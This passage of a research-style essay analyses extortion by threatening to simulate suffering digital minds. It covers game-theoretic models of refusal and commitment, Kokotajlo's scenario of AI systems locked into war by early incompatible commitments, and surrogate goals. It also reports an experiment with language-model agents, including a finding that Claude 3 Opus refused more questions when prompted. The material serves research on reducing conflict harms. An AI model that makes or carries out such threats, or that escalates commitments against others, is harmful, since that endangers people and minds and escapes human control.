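where *W* is the family's loss if the hostage dies and *q* is the chance that the police catch the kidnapper. If both *a* and *q* are 10 per cent, he can demand about a tenth of *W*. The family pays in full and the hostage goes free, although the kidnapper would never have had a good reason to kill.

So Bob can have reason to yield without believing that Alice has bound herself. If he sees a 10 per cent chance that she would run the program out of spite, he should yield whenever *H* is more than ten times *D*. In Selten's model, kidnapping is worthwhile when *aW*/(1 + *a*) is greater than *qX*, where *X* is the penalty for a kidnapper caught after releasing the hostage. For a threatener whom nobody could find, *q* would be close to zero, so even a slight reputation for irrationality would make the threat worthwhile.

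### Targets who never give in

Some targets will refuse whatever Alice does. They may have a policy of never yielding to threats, or they may think that machines feel nothing. Let *r* be the share of such refusers among the people she might threaten. Suppose she can't tell who they are and has committed herself to run the program if her target refuses. Her expected gain from making a threat is

(1 − *r*) × *d* − *r* × *c*,

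which is above zero only when

*r* < *d*/(*d* + *c*).

Schelling derived the same condition from a model in which *P* is the chance that a threat fails for any reason. He set the gain from success at 1 and the loss from failure at *Y*, so an all-or-nothing threat is worth making when *P* is less than 1/(1 + *Y*).

Suppose *d* is 100 and 60 per cent of targets are refusers. The threat is still to keep a million minds in pain for a year.

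| Cost of carrying out the threat (*c*) | Share of refusers that deters Alice | Her expected gain when 60 per cent refuse | Expected suffering per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 per cent | −20, so she makes no threat | None |
| 50 | About 67 per cent | 10 | 600,000 mind-years |
| 10 | About 91 per cent | 34 | 600,000 mind-years |
| 1 | About 99 per cent | 39.4 | 600,000 mind-years |

If Alice would lose as much by carrying out the threat as she hopes to gain from making it, she stops making threats once half of her targets refuse. If she would lose only a hundredth as much, she stops once about 99 in 100 refuse. Simulated hostages may belong at the bottom of the table, because a threatener doesn't have to capture, guard or feed them. If so, a refusal rate that would deter an ordinary kidnapper would hardly deter her.

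Refusal can even increase the hostages' suffering. At a cost of 1, raising the share of refusers from 60 to 90 per cent would raise the expected suffering from 600,000 to 900,000 mind-years per target, because Alice would still make the threat and would have to carry it out more often. The suffering would fall to zero only when the share reached about 99 per cent. The extra refusals would save the treaty in 90 per cent of cases instead of 60, so until nearly everyone refuses, more refusals protect the treaty but increase the suffering.

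It may be easier to raise *c* than *r*. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives Bob a button of his own in the money case, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. Since she demands $1,000, the share of refusers needed to deter her falls from 67 to 29 per cent. But if the deterrent fails, Bob loses $11,000 instead of $10,000.

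The same approach could work in the data centre. If 60 per cent of targets refuse, an expected penalty of about 66 for carrying out the threat would deter Alice, even though running the program costs her only 1. If she has only a one in ten chance of being caught, the actual penalty has to be about 660.

### Large threats and small ones

Someone whose threat might fail has a reason to keep it small. Schelling shows that a threatener can do this by committing to only a chance of carrying it out. Suppose *H* is ten times *D*. Bob will then yield if the program has more than a one in ten chance of running, and Alice's expected cost after a refusal falls to about a tenth of *c*. If *c* is 100, the share of targets who must refuse to deter her rises from 50 to about 91 per cent. A smaller threat is easier to make but does less damage when it fails, about 60,000 mind-years per target if 60 per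 cent refuse.

If carrying out a threat costs Alice 1 unit, moderation would save her only about half a unit per threat, so she has almost no reason to moderate. She may even have a reason to make larger threats. Schelling notes that his calculation assumes a fixed chance of failure, whereas a randomly chosen burglar is more likely to be deterred by a higher risk of conviction. Similarly, threatening more simulated minds might sway targets who care only a little about them or doubt that they can feel. Suppose that threatening ten times as many minds reduces the share of targets who refuse from 60 to 50 per cent, but carrying out the threat costs Alice ten times as much. Her expected gain rises from 39.4 to 45, while the expected suffering rises from 600,000 to 5 million mind-years.

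This is where scale matters most in the model, because the people who never yield determine how often the larger harm occurs.

### When the threatener can recognise refusers

If Alice could identify refusers with certainty, she would threaten only people who yield, so no threat would fail and Bob could protect himself by becoming a refuser. If she cannot recognize refusers, his resolve only slightly raises *r*, and he suffers *H* if she picks him. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes measures against extortion as a public good, which everyone wants but would prefer others to provide. Perfect recognition would make refusal a private good as well.

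Imperfect recognition helps much less. Suppose 60 of 100 targets are refusers, and a test identifies each person correctly nine times in ten. Forty-two people will look as though they would yield, and only six of them will refuse. Alice can profitably threaten this group even if she loses 100 each time she carries out a threat. Without the test, the risk of refusal would have deterred her from threatening anyone.

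The other 58 people look like refusers, and 54 of them are. If Alice loses 100 each time a threat fails, she leaves them alone. If she loses only 1, she threatens them too, because she gains 400 from the four who give in and loses 54 on the refusers. To protect people who look like refusers in this second case, the test would have to be right more than about 98.5 per cent of the time.

Targets who would yield to a threat also have a reason to pretend they wouldn't. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that a public vow can help make refusal believable, because the target would lose credibility by breaking it. But a vow distinguishes targets who would refuse from those who would yield only if the second group would lose too much by making the same vow. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) analyses a defender who can burn money to discourage an attack. When the gain from looking strong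 exceeds the cost of the signal, a weaker defender will send the strong defender's signal too, unless it has committed in advance not to. If it does send that signal, the attacker can't tell from it which type of defender he faces.

### Why rational parties still end up with executed threats

Carrying out a threat leaves both sides worse off than some agreement would have. Clifton (2020) compares this with war in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on conflict between powerful AI systems. The political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why rational states might fight: they can't trust each other to keep a settlement, they have private information that they are tempted to misrepresent, or they can't divide what they are fighting over. Lake, in *Rational Extremism*, applies the same three reasons to terrorism.

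Clifton thinks the third reason is the weakest. Two countries that both want an indivisible territory could agree on each side's chance of winning a war and hold a lottery with the same odds. Each would have the same chance of getting the territory as in a war, but without the losses from fighting. Alice and Bob could settle a single vote this way too, if each could trust the other to accept the result.

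#### Private information

Alice doesn't know how much Bob cares about simulated minds, and she can't find out by asking, because every target would claim not to care. Suppose that 60 per cent of targets would give up something worth 100 to her, and 90 per cent would give up something worth 40. If she loses 100 by carrying out the threat, the larger demand has an expected value of 20 and the smaller one 26, so she makes the smaller demand and one target in ten refuses. If she loses only 1, the larger demand is worth 59.6 and the smaller one 35.9, so she makes the larger demand and four in ten refuse. Nobody has behaved irrationally in either case, but when Alice loses less by carrying out a threat, she demands more and carries out threats four times as often.

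#### Incompatible commitments

Bob, like Dr. Evil, could protect himself by committing to refuse before Alice threatens him. Schelling warns that this works only if Bob shows he won't give in before Alice commits to her threat. Each side therefore wants to commit first, and if both commit before learning what the other has done, Bob refuses and Alice runs the program.

The standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In Clifton's version, both get 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, he gets −1 and the other gets 1. If they crash, both get −10. If neither can predict the other, there is an equilibrium in which each drives straight 10 per cent of the time, so they crash in one game out of a hundred. A driver who visibly throws away his steering wheel wins, but if both do this at once, they crash.

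Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) describes the general danger in *The Commitment Races problem*. He considers agents that care only about the consequences of their choices and ignore how the situation came about. They make threats whenever doing so benefits them, and they yield to any credible threat unless yielding would damage their reputation too much. Such agents gain by committing early, before they have thought carefully or learned much about one another. Which agent counts as first depends on who learns of whose commitment, so an agent that acts later can still be first if its rival has predicted what it will do.

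In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems commit early on to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One counts any demand for more than its opponent's share under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into war.

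The two rules can differ considerably. Suppose there are 100 units to share and the first system can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each system 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 33 and the second about 67. If each insists on the rule that favours it, their demands add up to 117.

Kokotajlo presents his claims as weakly held. He answers the objection that devastating threats are rare among people by saying that an AI might commit itself just by changing its own code, and that people might find some AI systems harder to retaliate against than other people. A later post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), argued that superintelligent systems could avoid the problem. Its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument within days, and now claims only that the proposed solution could keep a small overlap between commitments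 from escalating into disaster.

Openness doesn't clearly help. Clifton points out that a country that watches its rival closely is more likely to notice the rival building a commitment device, and so less likely to make an incompatible commitment in ignorance. But a country also has more reason to commit itself when its rival is watching.

#### Reputation and error

Alice may also carry out a threat to make the next target take her threats seriously. Let *b* be her gain from doing so, so that a refusal leaves her worse off by *c* − *b* instead of *c*. If *b* is greater than *c*, she wants to run the program even if she hasn't committed herself to it, and no number of refusers will deter her. When *c* is 1 and *d* is 100, *b* only has to be slightly more than a hundredth of the demand. Revenge, publicity or enjoyment of cruelty would have the same effect in the model.

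A damaged reputation could also push *b* below zero. *Factors of extortion scenarios* predicts that carrying out threats would harm the threatener's reputation in most cases, because other people would stop trusting him and lose interest in trading with him. Bob's reputation matters too. If yielding once would bring ten more demands of the same size, and he would yield to those as well, he would lose 11*D* in total.

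Finally, a threatener may carry out a threat by mistake. Schelling's examples are a gun that goes off before the victim can hand over his money and a guard dog that bites people who aren't trespassing. If Alice's program has a 1 per cent chance of starting even after Bob yields, each successful threat brings an expected 10,000 mind-years of suffering. Alice has a reason to prevent such accidents only as far as they harm her, and they harm her very little when the hostages are cheap to simulate.

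### Proof, secrecy and the off switch

Two of the features that distinguish simulated hostages, their low cost and their number, favour Alice in this model, but it is harder for her to prove that a refusal would lead to minds that really suffer. Let *p* be the probability Bob assigns to this. He yields when *pH* is greater than *D*, so if *p* is 1 per cent, the harm has to be more than a hundred times as bad for him as losing the treaty. Alice could show him her machines and her code, but she could not prove that the minds can feel, because there are no agreed criteria for digital consciousness. Adding hostages makes up for Bob's doubt only if his doubt does not grow with their number, and Hanson thought that it should grow.

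Hiding the computer protects Alice from punishment but makes her threat harder to prove. Schelling describes the same dilemma in military affairs, where a country that displays a weapon to prove it exists may help its enemy prepare a defence.

Secrecy also weakens Alice's motive to carry out the threat. Schelling writes that others must be able to clearly observe the punishment's effects. If nobody can check whether Alice ran the program, she can save the electricity and say she ran it, with the same effect on her reputation. Bob can work this out too, so an entirely secret simulation threat is much like the empty threat at the start, unless Alice enjoys cruelty or has a commitment that others can verify. The most dangerous case would be one where outsiders could confirm the hostages' suffering but could not stop it.

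Simulations are easy to stop, and Alice can credibly promise to stop hers if Bob yields, because continuing would only cost her money. A kidnapper, by contrast, may fear that a released hostage will lead the police to him, and Iqbal and colleagues show that killing the hostage can become rational if release makes capture more likely. Simulations can also start small. Schelling argues that someone who can divide a threat into steps can prove his willingness on the first few, with little harm to himself.

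But an off switch makes it harder to commit to the whole threat. If Alice can stop at any moment, she has to decide repeatedly whether to continue, and each time she would save money by stopping. Schelling notes that once a threat has failed, both sides have an interest in undoing the commitment, although they may disagree about how. Unlike an explosion, a simulation would leave them time to do this.

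When the harm has already begun, as it had with the aliens, the two sides bargain over how soon it will end. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) models an attacker and a victim who take turns making offers while the victim's losses grow. If the lowest sum the attacker would accept is low enough that the talks can go on indefinitely, and the rate of loss changes slowly, the victim does well to immediately accept any opening demand below about half of the total loss it would otherwise suffer. For a target like Fred, half the suffering of a trillion minds would justify a very large payment. The result depends on the attacker stopping once paid.

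### Is a consistent refuser safe?

Even perfect prediction doesn't guarantee that nobody will threaten a person who is certain to refuse. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes two agents who can read each other's source code. The threatener might give up because it foresees a refusal, or the target might yield because it foresees that the threatener will carry out the threat. Neither outcome is the obvious solution. The worse predictor may even have the advantage, because it can make a commitment that the better predictor will see and have to adapt to.

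Governments that vow never to bargain with hostage-takers rely on the same idea. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used a game to find out when a government would want to bind itself in this way. The government first decides how much to spend on preventing attacks, which affects the chance that an attempt to take hostages will fail. The terrorists then attack if they expect to gain. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, list the conditions under which the vow works:

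- The terrorists believe it.
- The government knows in advance what refusing will cost it.
- The terrorists gain only if the government gives in.
- The government spends enough on prevention to make hostage-taking fail.

Sandler and Arce doubt that any of these conditions holds in practice. A government may make its vow sincerely but abandon it when terrorists seize someone important enough. The Reagan administration, for example, traded arms for hostages in 1985 and 1986. Terrorists who believe the vow may still attack for publicity or martyrdom. *To Negotiate or Not to Negotiate, That is the Question* uses a different model and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that strict refusal never lowers a government's costs.

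Simulated hostages make the second condition especially hard to meet. A government can estimate how many citizens a terrorist group might seize, but a digital threatener might name any number of victims. Bob may be sure he would refuse to save a million minds but much less sure about a trillion. Alice then has a reason to look for the number at which he would give in, and if she misjudges it, she has committed herself to a larger harm than she would otherwise have threatened.

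A refuser is safe, then, if the threatener knows before committing herself that he won't give in, makes no mistakes, and gains nothing from carrying out the threat or making an example of him. Because these conditions are hard to meet, Clifton's agenda also considers ways to redirect threats, such as surrogate goals, which are added goals meant to draw threats away from what an agent really cares about.

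Bob might also be able to avoid the contest of wills. Schelling mentions the compulsory secret ballot as a protection against threats. If Bob has no way to prove how he voted, Alice can't make her program depend on his vote, and he doesn't have to convince her that he would have refused.

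## Proposals to make executed threats less harmful

A secret ballot would stop Alice from threatening Bob over his vote. Other proposals would leave her able to threaten him, but are meant to ensure that nobody suffers if he refuses.

### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that extortionists will threaten it instead of the agent's other goals. Tobias Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, imagines someone who fears death threats and comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist would then threaten to make the sphere, and if the victim refused to comply, carrying out the threat would produce a lump of metal instead of a death. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed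 the idea in unpublished work in 2016, Baumann coined the name in 2017, and Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea.

People can't easily choose what to care about, so Baumann thinks the method suits AI systems better. Suppose Bob hands his vote to an AI agent that dreads the sphere exactly as much as a million minds in pain. In the earlier example, Alice gained 100 if her target yielded, lost 1 by carrying out the threat and was refused 60 per cent of the time. If she also loses 1 by carrying out the threat involving the sphere, she still gains 39.4 on average and Bob still loses the treaty in 40 per cent of cases. But the expected suffering falls from 600,000 mind-years to zero.

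This works only if Alice finds the sphere as useful a threat as the simulation, and if Bob's agent gives in to it as often as it would have given in to the original threat. If the agent gives in less often, Alice will go back to threatening the minds, and if it gives in more often, she gains more from extortion than before. Baumann adds that a change that makes threats less rewarding for extortionists might lead them to punish people for adopting it, by targeting what those people originally cared about.

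The agent also mustn't waste effort on preventing spheres when nobody is making threats. Baumann's sphere is so specific that one would hardly ever turn up by accident. He also suggests a dormant version, in which the agent cares only about spheres made to carry out a threat. The agent would then have to distinguish threats from trades, which was already difficult when Alice proposed to cancel a million happy lives. A threatener who wants more leverage might add the minds to her threat, so Baumann recommends a goal with no upper limit, which would let her threaten to make a bigger sphere instead.

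### Threateners who ignore the surrogate

If the agent is equally averse to both outcomes, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. But a threatener who overlooks the surrogate, perhaps through incompetence, will then face an agent that refuses more often than Bob wanted, which puts real minds at greater risk.

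Alice may also know something about her costs that Bob doesn't, which Baumann regards as one of the two main obstacles in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a threatener who alone knows what each threat would cost her, for instance in damage to her reputation. Suppose Bob thinks the sphere would cost Alice 1, but it would really cost her 5. Threatening the sphere is then worth 37 to her and threatening the minds is worth 39.4, so she threatens the minds. To make her threaten the sphere instead, Bob's agent would have to yield to that threat about 42 per cent of the time rather than 40. If the sphere would cost her 50, the agent would have to yield about 60 per cent of the time. Bob must therefore weaken his bargaining position to protect the minds, and he doesn't know by how much.

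Cheap simulated hostages make it harder in one way to replace a threatened harm with a less harmful surrogate, because a threatener won't choose a surrogate that costs more. But the threatener could choose a cheaper one, such as having the target burn a small sum of money. No surrogate will satisfy a threatener who enjoys cruelty or wants the publicity that only real victims would bring.

Another problem arises when other people also care about the minds. If the whole parliament cares about simulated suffering, a threat to a million minds puts pressure on every member, but a threat to make Bob's sphere puts pressure only on Bob's agent. Baumann discusses the same problem with relatives who all want the same person to live but choose different surrogates. They would do better to agree on one, but people whose concerns only partly overlap may not want to share a surrogate, because they would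 then attract threats meant for others. Baumann sees no obvious way to coordinate the choice.

### Proving that the goal is real

Alice has to believe that Bob's agent really wants to avoid the sphere. People usually infer what someone values from what they do, and a well-designed agent spends nothing on preventing spheres until someone threatens to make one. Baumann therefore sees a conflict between making the goal credible and keeping it from interfering with everything else the agent does. The agent could demonstrate the goal by spending some money on preventing spheres, but Bob would consider that money wasted. Baumann hopes that others will be able to inspect the goals of advanced AI systems directly. If Alice thinks the goal is a ruse, she threatens the minds instead, and Bob is no worse off than he would have been without the goal, provided that his agent still responds to that threat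 as before.

The agent must also keep the surrogate goal. Once it dreads spheres, it has a reason to adopt a second surrogate to protect itself from threats about the first, or to remove the first. Yudkowsky thought this instability made the idea unworkable. Baumann replies that the agent could commit to keeping its new values, and that an agent following updateless decision theory wouldn't need to change its values, because it could follow a policy of responding to certain threats as though it dreaded spheres.

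With simulated hostages, the surrogate could make Alice's threat too convincing. She can't prove that her minds would feel anything, but she can show Bob's agent a platinum sphere. If Bob thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the minds would suffer, his agent should be only as averse to the sphere as Bob is to that chance. Otherwise the agent will give in to a threat involving the sphere when Bob would have refused to give in to one involving the simulation. Baumann generally advises tying the surrogate closely to the original goal, so that when one becomes easier or harder to threaten, so does the other.

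Baumann also proposes a bolder version, in which the agent has the goal of preventing something its owner would welcome. Bob's agent might aim to prevent the creation of a million happy minds, so if Alice carried out her threat, she would be giving those minds good lives. Baumann calls this variant especially brittle. The agent would have to oppose those lives only when they resulted from a threat, or it would oppose happy minds everywhere.

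### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes nobody worse off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) defines a safe one as a changed game in which every party is certain to do at least as well as in the original game, even if nobody can predict how the original would have gone.

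In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, want the same desert, which contains oil. Each leaves the decision to a commission whose judgement it trusts. Each commission chooses whether to raise an army, and whether to demand the desert or let the other country have it. If only one country arms, it gains 5 and the other suffers a disastrous loss of 5, so both commissions will arm. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

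The countries instead instruct their commissions not to raise armies. They also tell the commissions to treat a clash of demands as though it were war, perhaps by paying them according to the middle column of this table. Aliceland's result comes first in each pair of numbers.

| What the commissions do | Original game, with armies | Modified game, as the commissions must score it | Modified game, as the countries experience it |
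|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The second game is the same as the first for the commissions, so they should be just as willing to make demands. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and all other outcomes stay the same, so neither country can lose from the change, however likely war was. In the one equilibrium that treats the two sides alike, each commission makes a demand a quarter of the time, so war breaks out in one case out of sixteen. Replacing it raises each country's average result from 0.75 to 1.

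The argument rests on two assumptions about the commissions. First, they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such options doesn't change how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Schelling's work on focal points casts some doubt on the second assumption, because people often coordinate on an option just because its label stands out. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that any context that affects the decision should be part of the description of the game.

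Each country must also make its instruction conditional on the other giving a matching one. Otherwise, an armed neighbour could invade. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that neither side gains by departing from such a pair of instructions, as long as the original game would have given each side at least what its opponent couldn't prevent it from getting. Some games also have improvements that only one side needs to adopt. This matters for Bob, who might be able to redesign his own agent but can't reasonably expect Alice to redesign hers.

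When both sides cooperate, payments between them can make more arrangements possible. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a scheme in which the players first commit to what they will do and pay for each pair of otherwise meaningless tokens, and then choose their tokens. In the paper's version of Chicken, a crash gives each driver −9. A driver can also concede completely, which gives the other driver 8 and himself 0, though he would never choose this on his own. With tokens and payments, the drivers can turn every payoff *v* into *v*/2 + 2.5. The driver who wins still gets 5, the one who swerves gets 3 instead of 1, and two drivers who both choose the "dare" token get an average of −2 each instead of −9, because they crash in five cases out of twelve and otherwise both swerve.

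Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that, in randomly generated games, such payments substantially increased how often improvements existed and how large they were. If the players can also sell an outsider a contract that pays according to the tokens, improvements exist in nearly every game where one side's gain isn't always the other's loss. A simulation threat meets that condition, because both sides lose if Alice carries it out. But Alice might not be willing to sign a contract with her victim.

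### When rational agents would agree

Both sides may refuse a safe Pareto improvement that would benefit them if each fears looking weak for being willing to accept it. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study players who each submit a computer program that acts for them and can read the other programs' code. Each player chooses the program that seems best given their beliefs about the others' programs, but those beliefs may be wrong.

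For example, two AI assistants might be arranging a meeting between their owners, A and B. The first slot is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, the second is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. Each owner may be confident that the other will give way, so A insists on the first slot and B on the second. A renegotiating program works out what the two original programs would do. If they would fail to agree, and both sides have named the same better outcome as a fallback, it chooses that outcome. Otherwise it does what the original program would have done. Here, both owners could name the third slot as their fallback and get 1 each.

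DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that each player is certain others won't punish a program merely for being willing to renegotiate. They prove that every player then expects to do at least as well with some renegotiating program as with one that never renegotiates. The players still have to choose the same fallback, and they could disagree about that too. In a second version, each program therefore announces a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other program, and a fixed rule chooses from the overlap. Under a further assumption of the same kind, players will be willing to use programs that guarantee each of them at least its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one player without making another worse off. In the meeting game, this guarantees each player at least 1.

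The efficient outcomes for Alice and Bob are that he gives up the treaty or that she drops the matter. The theorem would thus guarantee that Alice never runs the program and that Bob loses no more than the treaty, though he could still lose that. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that players can't always count on more than this minimum.

Nobody has yet built agents that satisfy all the assumptions. The players must be able to read each other's programs exactly and must submit their own independently. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk adds that the players need to verify what a program would have done if they had chosen differently. It reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument still holds when one side commits first, but leaves checking this to future work. It also argues that the second version invites exploitation because it offers its fallback unconditionally.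 *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores a less demanding kind of commitment that others can verify afterwards.

### Would there be more threats?

People take more risks when they have insurance, and Bob might too. Once refusing a threat leads to nothing worse than a lump of platinum, he has a reason to build an agent that always refuses. But if Alice notices this, threats involving the platinum sphere will no longer work as well as threats against the minds, and she will go back to threatening the minds.

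The incentive to make more threats is clearest in schemes that also reduce what Alice loses by carrying one out. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda describes one in which the parties accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The simulation could not contain anyone able to feel, or it would recreate the harm it was meant to prevent. If such a scheme cut Alice's loss from 50 to 1, the share of refusers needed to deter her would rise from about 67 to 99 per cent. She would therefore have to promise to bargain as if she would still lose 50 when a threat failed.

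The agenda considers two definitions of that promise. Under the first, an agent demands the same whether or not the other side joins the scheme. This might not be enough, because an agent could demand 60 per cent of a disputed resource from everyone if it expects most of them to join, even though it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known the other side would stay out. The second definition rules this out by requiring the agent to demand what it would have demanded with that knowledge. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter rule is necessary. If it is, Bob should probably give his agent the surrogate before it makes any bargaining decisions, so that the agent setting his terms has something to lose when a threat fails.

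### Tests on language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried to give surrogate goals to agents built on large language models. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an entry in its business directory or it will spread damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas, which the model was supposed to ignore.

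The researchers first measured how often each model gave in to the ordinary threat, usually from 20 attempts per scenario. They then tried to make it give in to the money-burning threat equally often, using four methods:

- Prompting: they explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning: they trained the model further on examples that paired surrogate threats with its responses to ordinary ones.
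- Three steps: one prompt asked whether the text contained a surrogate threat, a second translated it into the ordinary threat, and a third asked for a response to the translation without mentioning surrogate goals.
- Three steps with training: they also fine-tuned a model to do the translation.

The main measure was the average squared difference between the two rates of giving in. Fine-tuning brought the rates closest together, the three-step method did almost as well, and simple prompting did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In a separate set of 1,216 scenarios, in which money might burn but nobody was threatening to burn it, it changed the models' behaviour by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points. Fine-tuned models changed by about 9 points, and models that had only a prompt and couldn't reason in writing before answering changed by more than 10. Simple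 prompting also made Claude 3 Opus, but not GPT-4, do much worse on some standard tests of ability, apparently because Claude refused more questions.

These results show that developers can give a model roughly the right responses without disturbing much else, but the test was easy. Every surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart, and the model could only give in or refuse. Some models initially never gave in, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to write prompts that produced more varied and sensible behaviour. GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that its three-step results covered only 55 scenarios. The researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024, on a model that is now several generations old.

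The larger gap in the evidence concerns threateners. No threatener in the experiment had to choose between the two targets, so the experiment provides no evidence that a threatener would choose the harmless one or believe that the goal was real. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests measure how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test for a different failure, in which a model recommends a hasty commitment that would rule out safe Pareto improvements later.

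### Bans, inspection and treaties

A government could also discourage the original threat by banning the creation of suffering digital minds, so that Alice would risk punishment whenever she carried out her threat. If 60 per cent of targets refuse and she has a one in ten chance of being caught, the penalty has to be about 660 to deter her. If inspectors of large computing sites raised that chance to one in two, a penalty of about 130 would be enough.

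Inspection is likely to work best against the largest threats, since the computers needed for astronomical suffering would be harder to hide than those needed for a million minds. Saad's warning about small, closed machines still applies to smaller threats. The victims may not help the inspectors. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out that people could design digital minds never to complain, and that moral progress has often depended on wronged groups speaking up for themselves. Inspectors would also need the power to switch a simulation off, because if they could only confirm that it was running, they would give Alice the proof her threat lacks.

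A ban on creating suffering wouldn't cover threats to withhold good lives. Alice wouldn't break it by canceling plans to create a million happy minds. To stop her from deleting happy minds that already exist, the law would also have to protect their lives.

A ban might also work badly with a surrogate goal. Baumann notes that a harmless surrogate can become the more attractive target because death threats are illegal. A ban would likewise push Alice from threatening the minds to threatening to make the sphere, as Bob intended. But if Bob had no surrogate goal, a strong enough ban would have deterred her from threatening him at all, and he would have kept the treaty. Since she can legally make a platinum sphere for 1, she would instead gain 39.4 on average by threatening to make one, and Bob would lose the treaty in 40 per cent of cases. To prevent this, the law would have to forbid the demand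 itself, whatever Alice threatened to do. Courts would then need a rule for telling threats from offers, and Nozick's two baselines can lead to different answers.

National laws can't restrain a government that makes such threats, or a company that moves its computers abroad. A treaty could, but it would benefit parties who care about digital minds much more than those who don't. The latter would give up a means of pressure, and they might demand something in return for signing. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that the parties would agree on a legal system that prevented value-destroying threats, or that it would remain stable if they did. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide recommends groundwork that doesn't depend on such an agreement, including moral norms against risking large-scale suffering and political institutions that make compromise easier.

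## Evidence from kidnapping, ransomware and tests of AI agents

No simulation threat against morally relevant minds is on record, so evidence about how people would make or respond to such threats has to come from threats that are only partly similar.

| Kind of evidence | What it shares with a simulation threat | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Kidnapping by terrorists | The hostages are third parties, and some governments have a known policy of refusing | Kidnappers have to capture and guard people who already exist |
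| Ransomware | The hostage is a file, which criminals can copy, keep or publish at little cost | Victims pay mainly to protect their own organisations |
| Threats to animals | The target's only reason to pay is concern for beings whose interests many people disregard | The known cases are few and small, and may have been jokes |
| Tests of AI agents | The threatener is a machine | Researchers set up the situation, and it contained no simulated hostages |

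### Does refusing ransom deter kidnappers?

The United States has had a policy of refusing concessions to terrorist kidnappers since 1973, when the group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum. President Nixon said publicly that his government would not give in to blackmail, and hours later the terrorists murdered both men and a Belgian official. American officials have since defended the policy mainly as a deterrent. In 2012 one of them, David Cohen, claimed that kidnappers seemed to be avoiding Americans and Britons because they knew they would get no ransom.

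In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) tested this idea on kidnappings between 1978 and 2013. They compared the United States and Britain with two overlapping groups: the rest of the European Union, and ten countries (eight of them in the EU) with a record of making concessions, such as France, Germany and Italy. Their statistical model treats the number of kidnappings each month as the chance outcome of an underlying rate, and estimates from the data when that rate changed. They then estimated how much the rate rose after kidnappers won concessions.

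They found that kidnappers' successes encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 per cent more over the whole period from 1978. Sandler called this "trading one for one" in a university press release by Horner (2016), *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*. He meant that each hostage a government frees by giving in leads to roughly one more kidnapping.

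The groups behaved more alike than their reputations suggest. Between 2001 and 2013, kidnappers won concessions in 10.7 per cent of cases involving Americans, 10.4 per cent of those involving Britons and 23.8 per cent of those involving citizens of the ten conceding countries. Because kidnappers won some concessions in every group, the study provides little evidence about a target who never gives in.

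*Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), a paper for the research institute RAND, found little sign that it does. Jenkins used a database that lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016. There were 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 48 in the following decade. Americans were the most frequent victims and Britons came second, with 149, although both governments refuse to pay ransoms. Jenkins warns that an average of eight American victims a year is too few to support firm conclusions.

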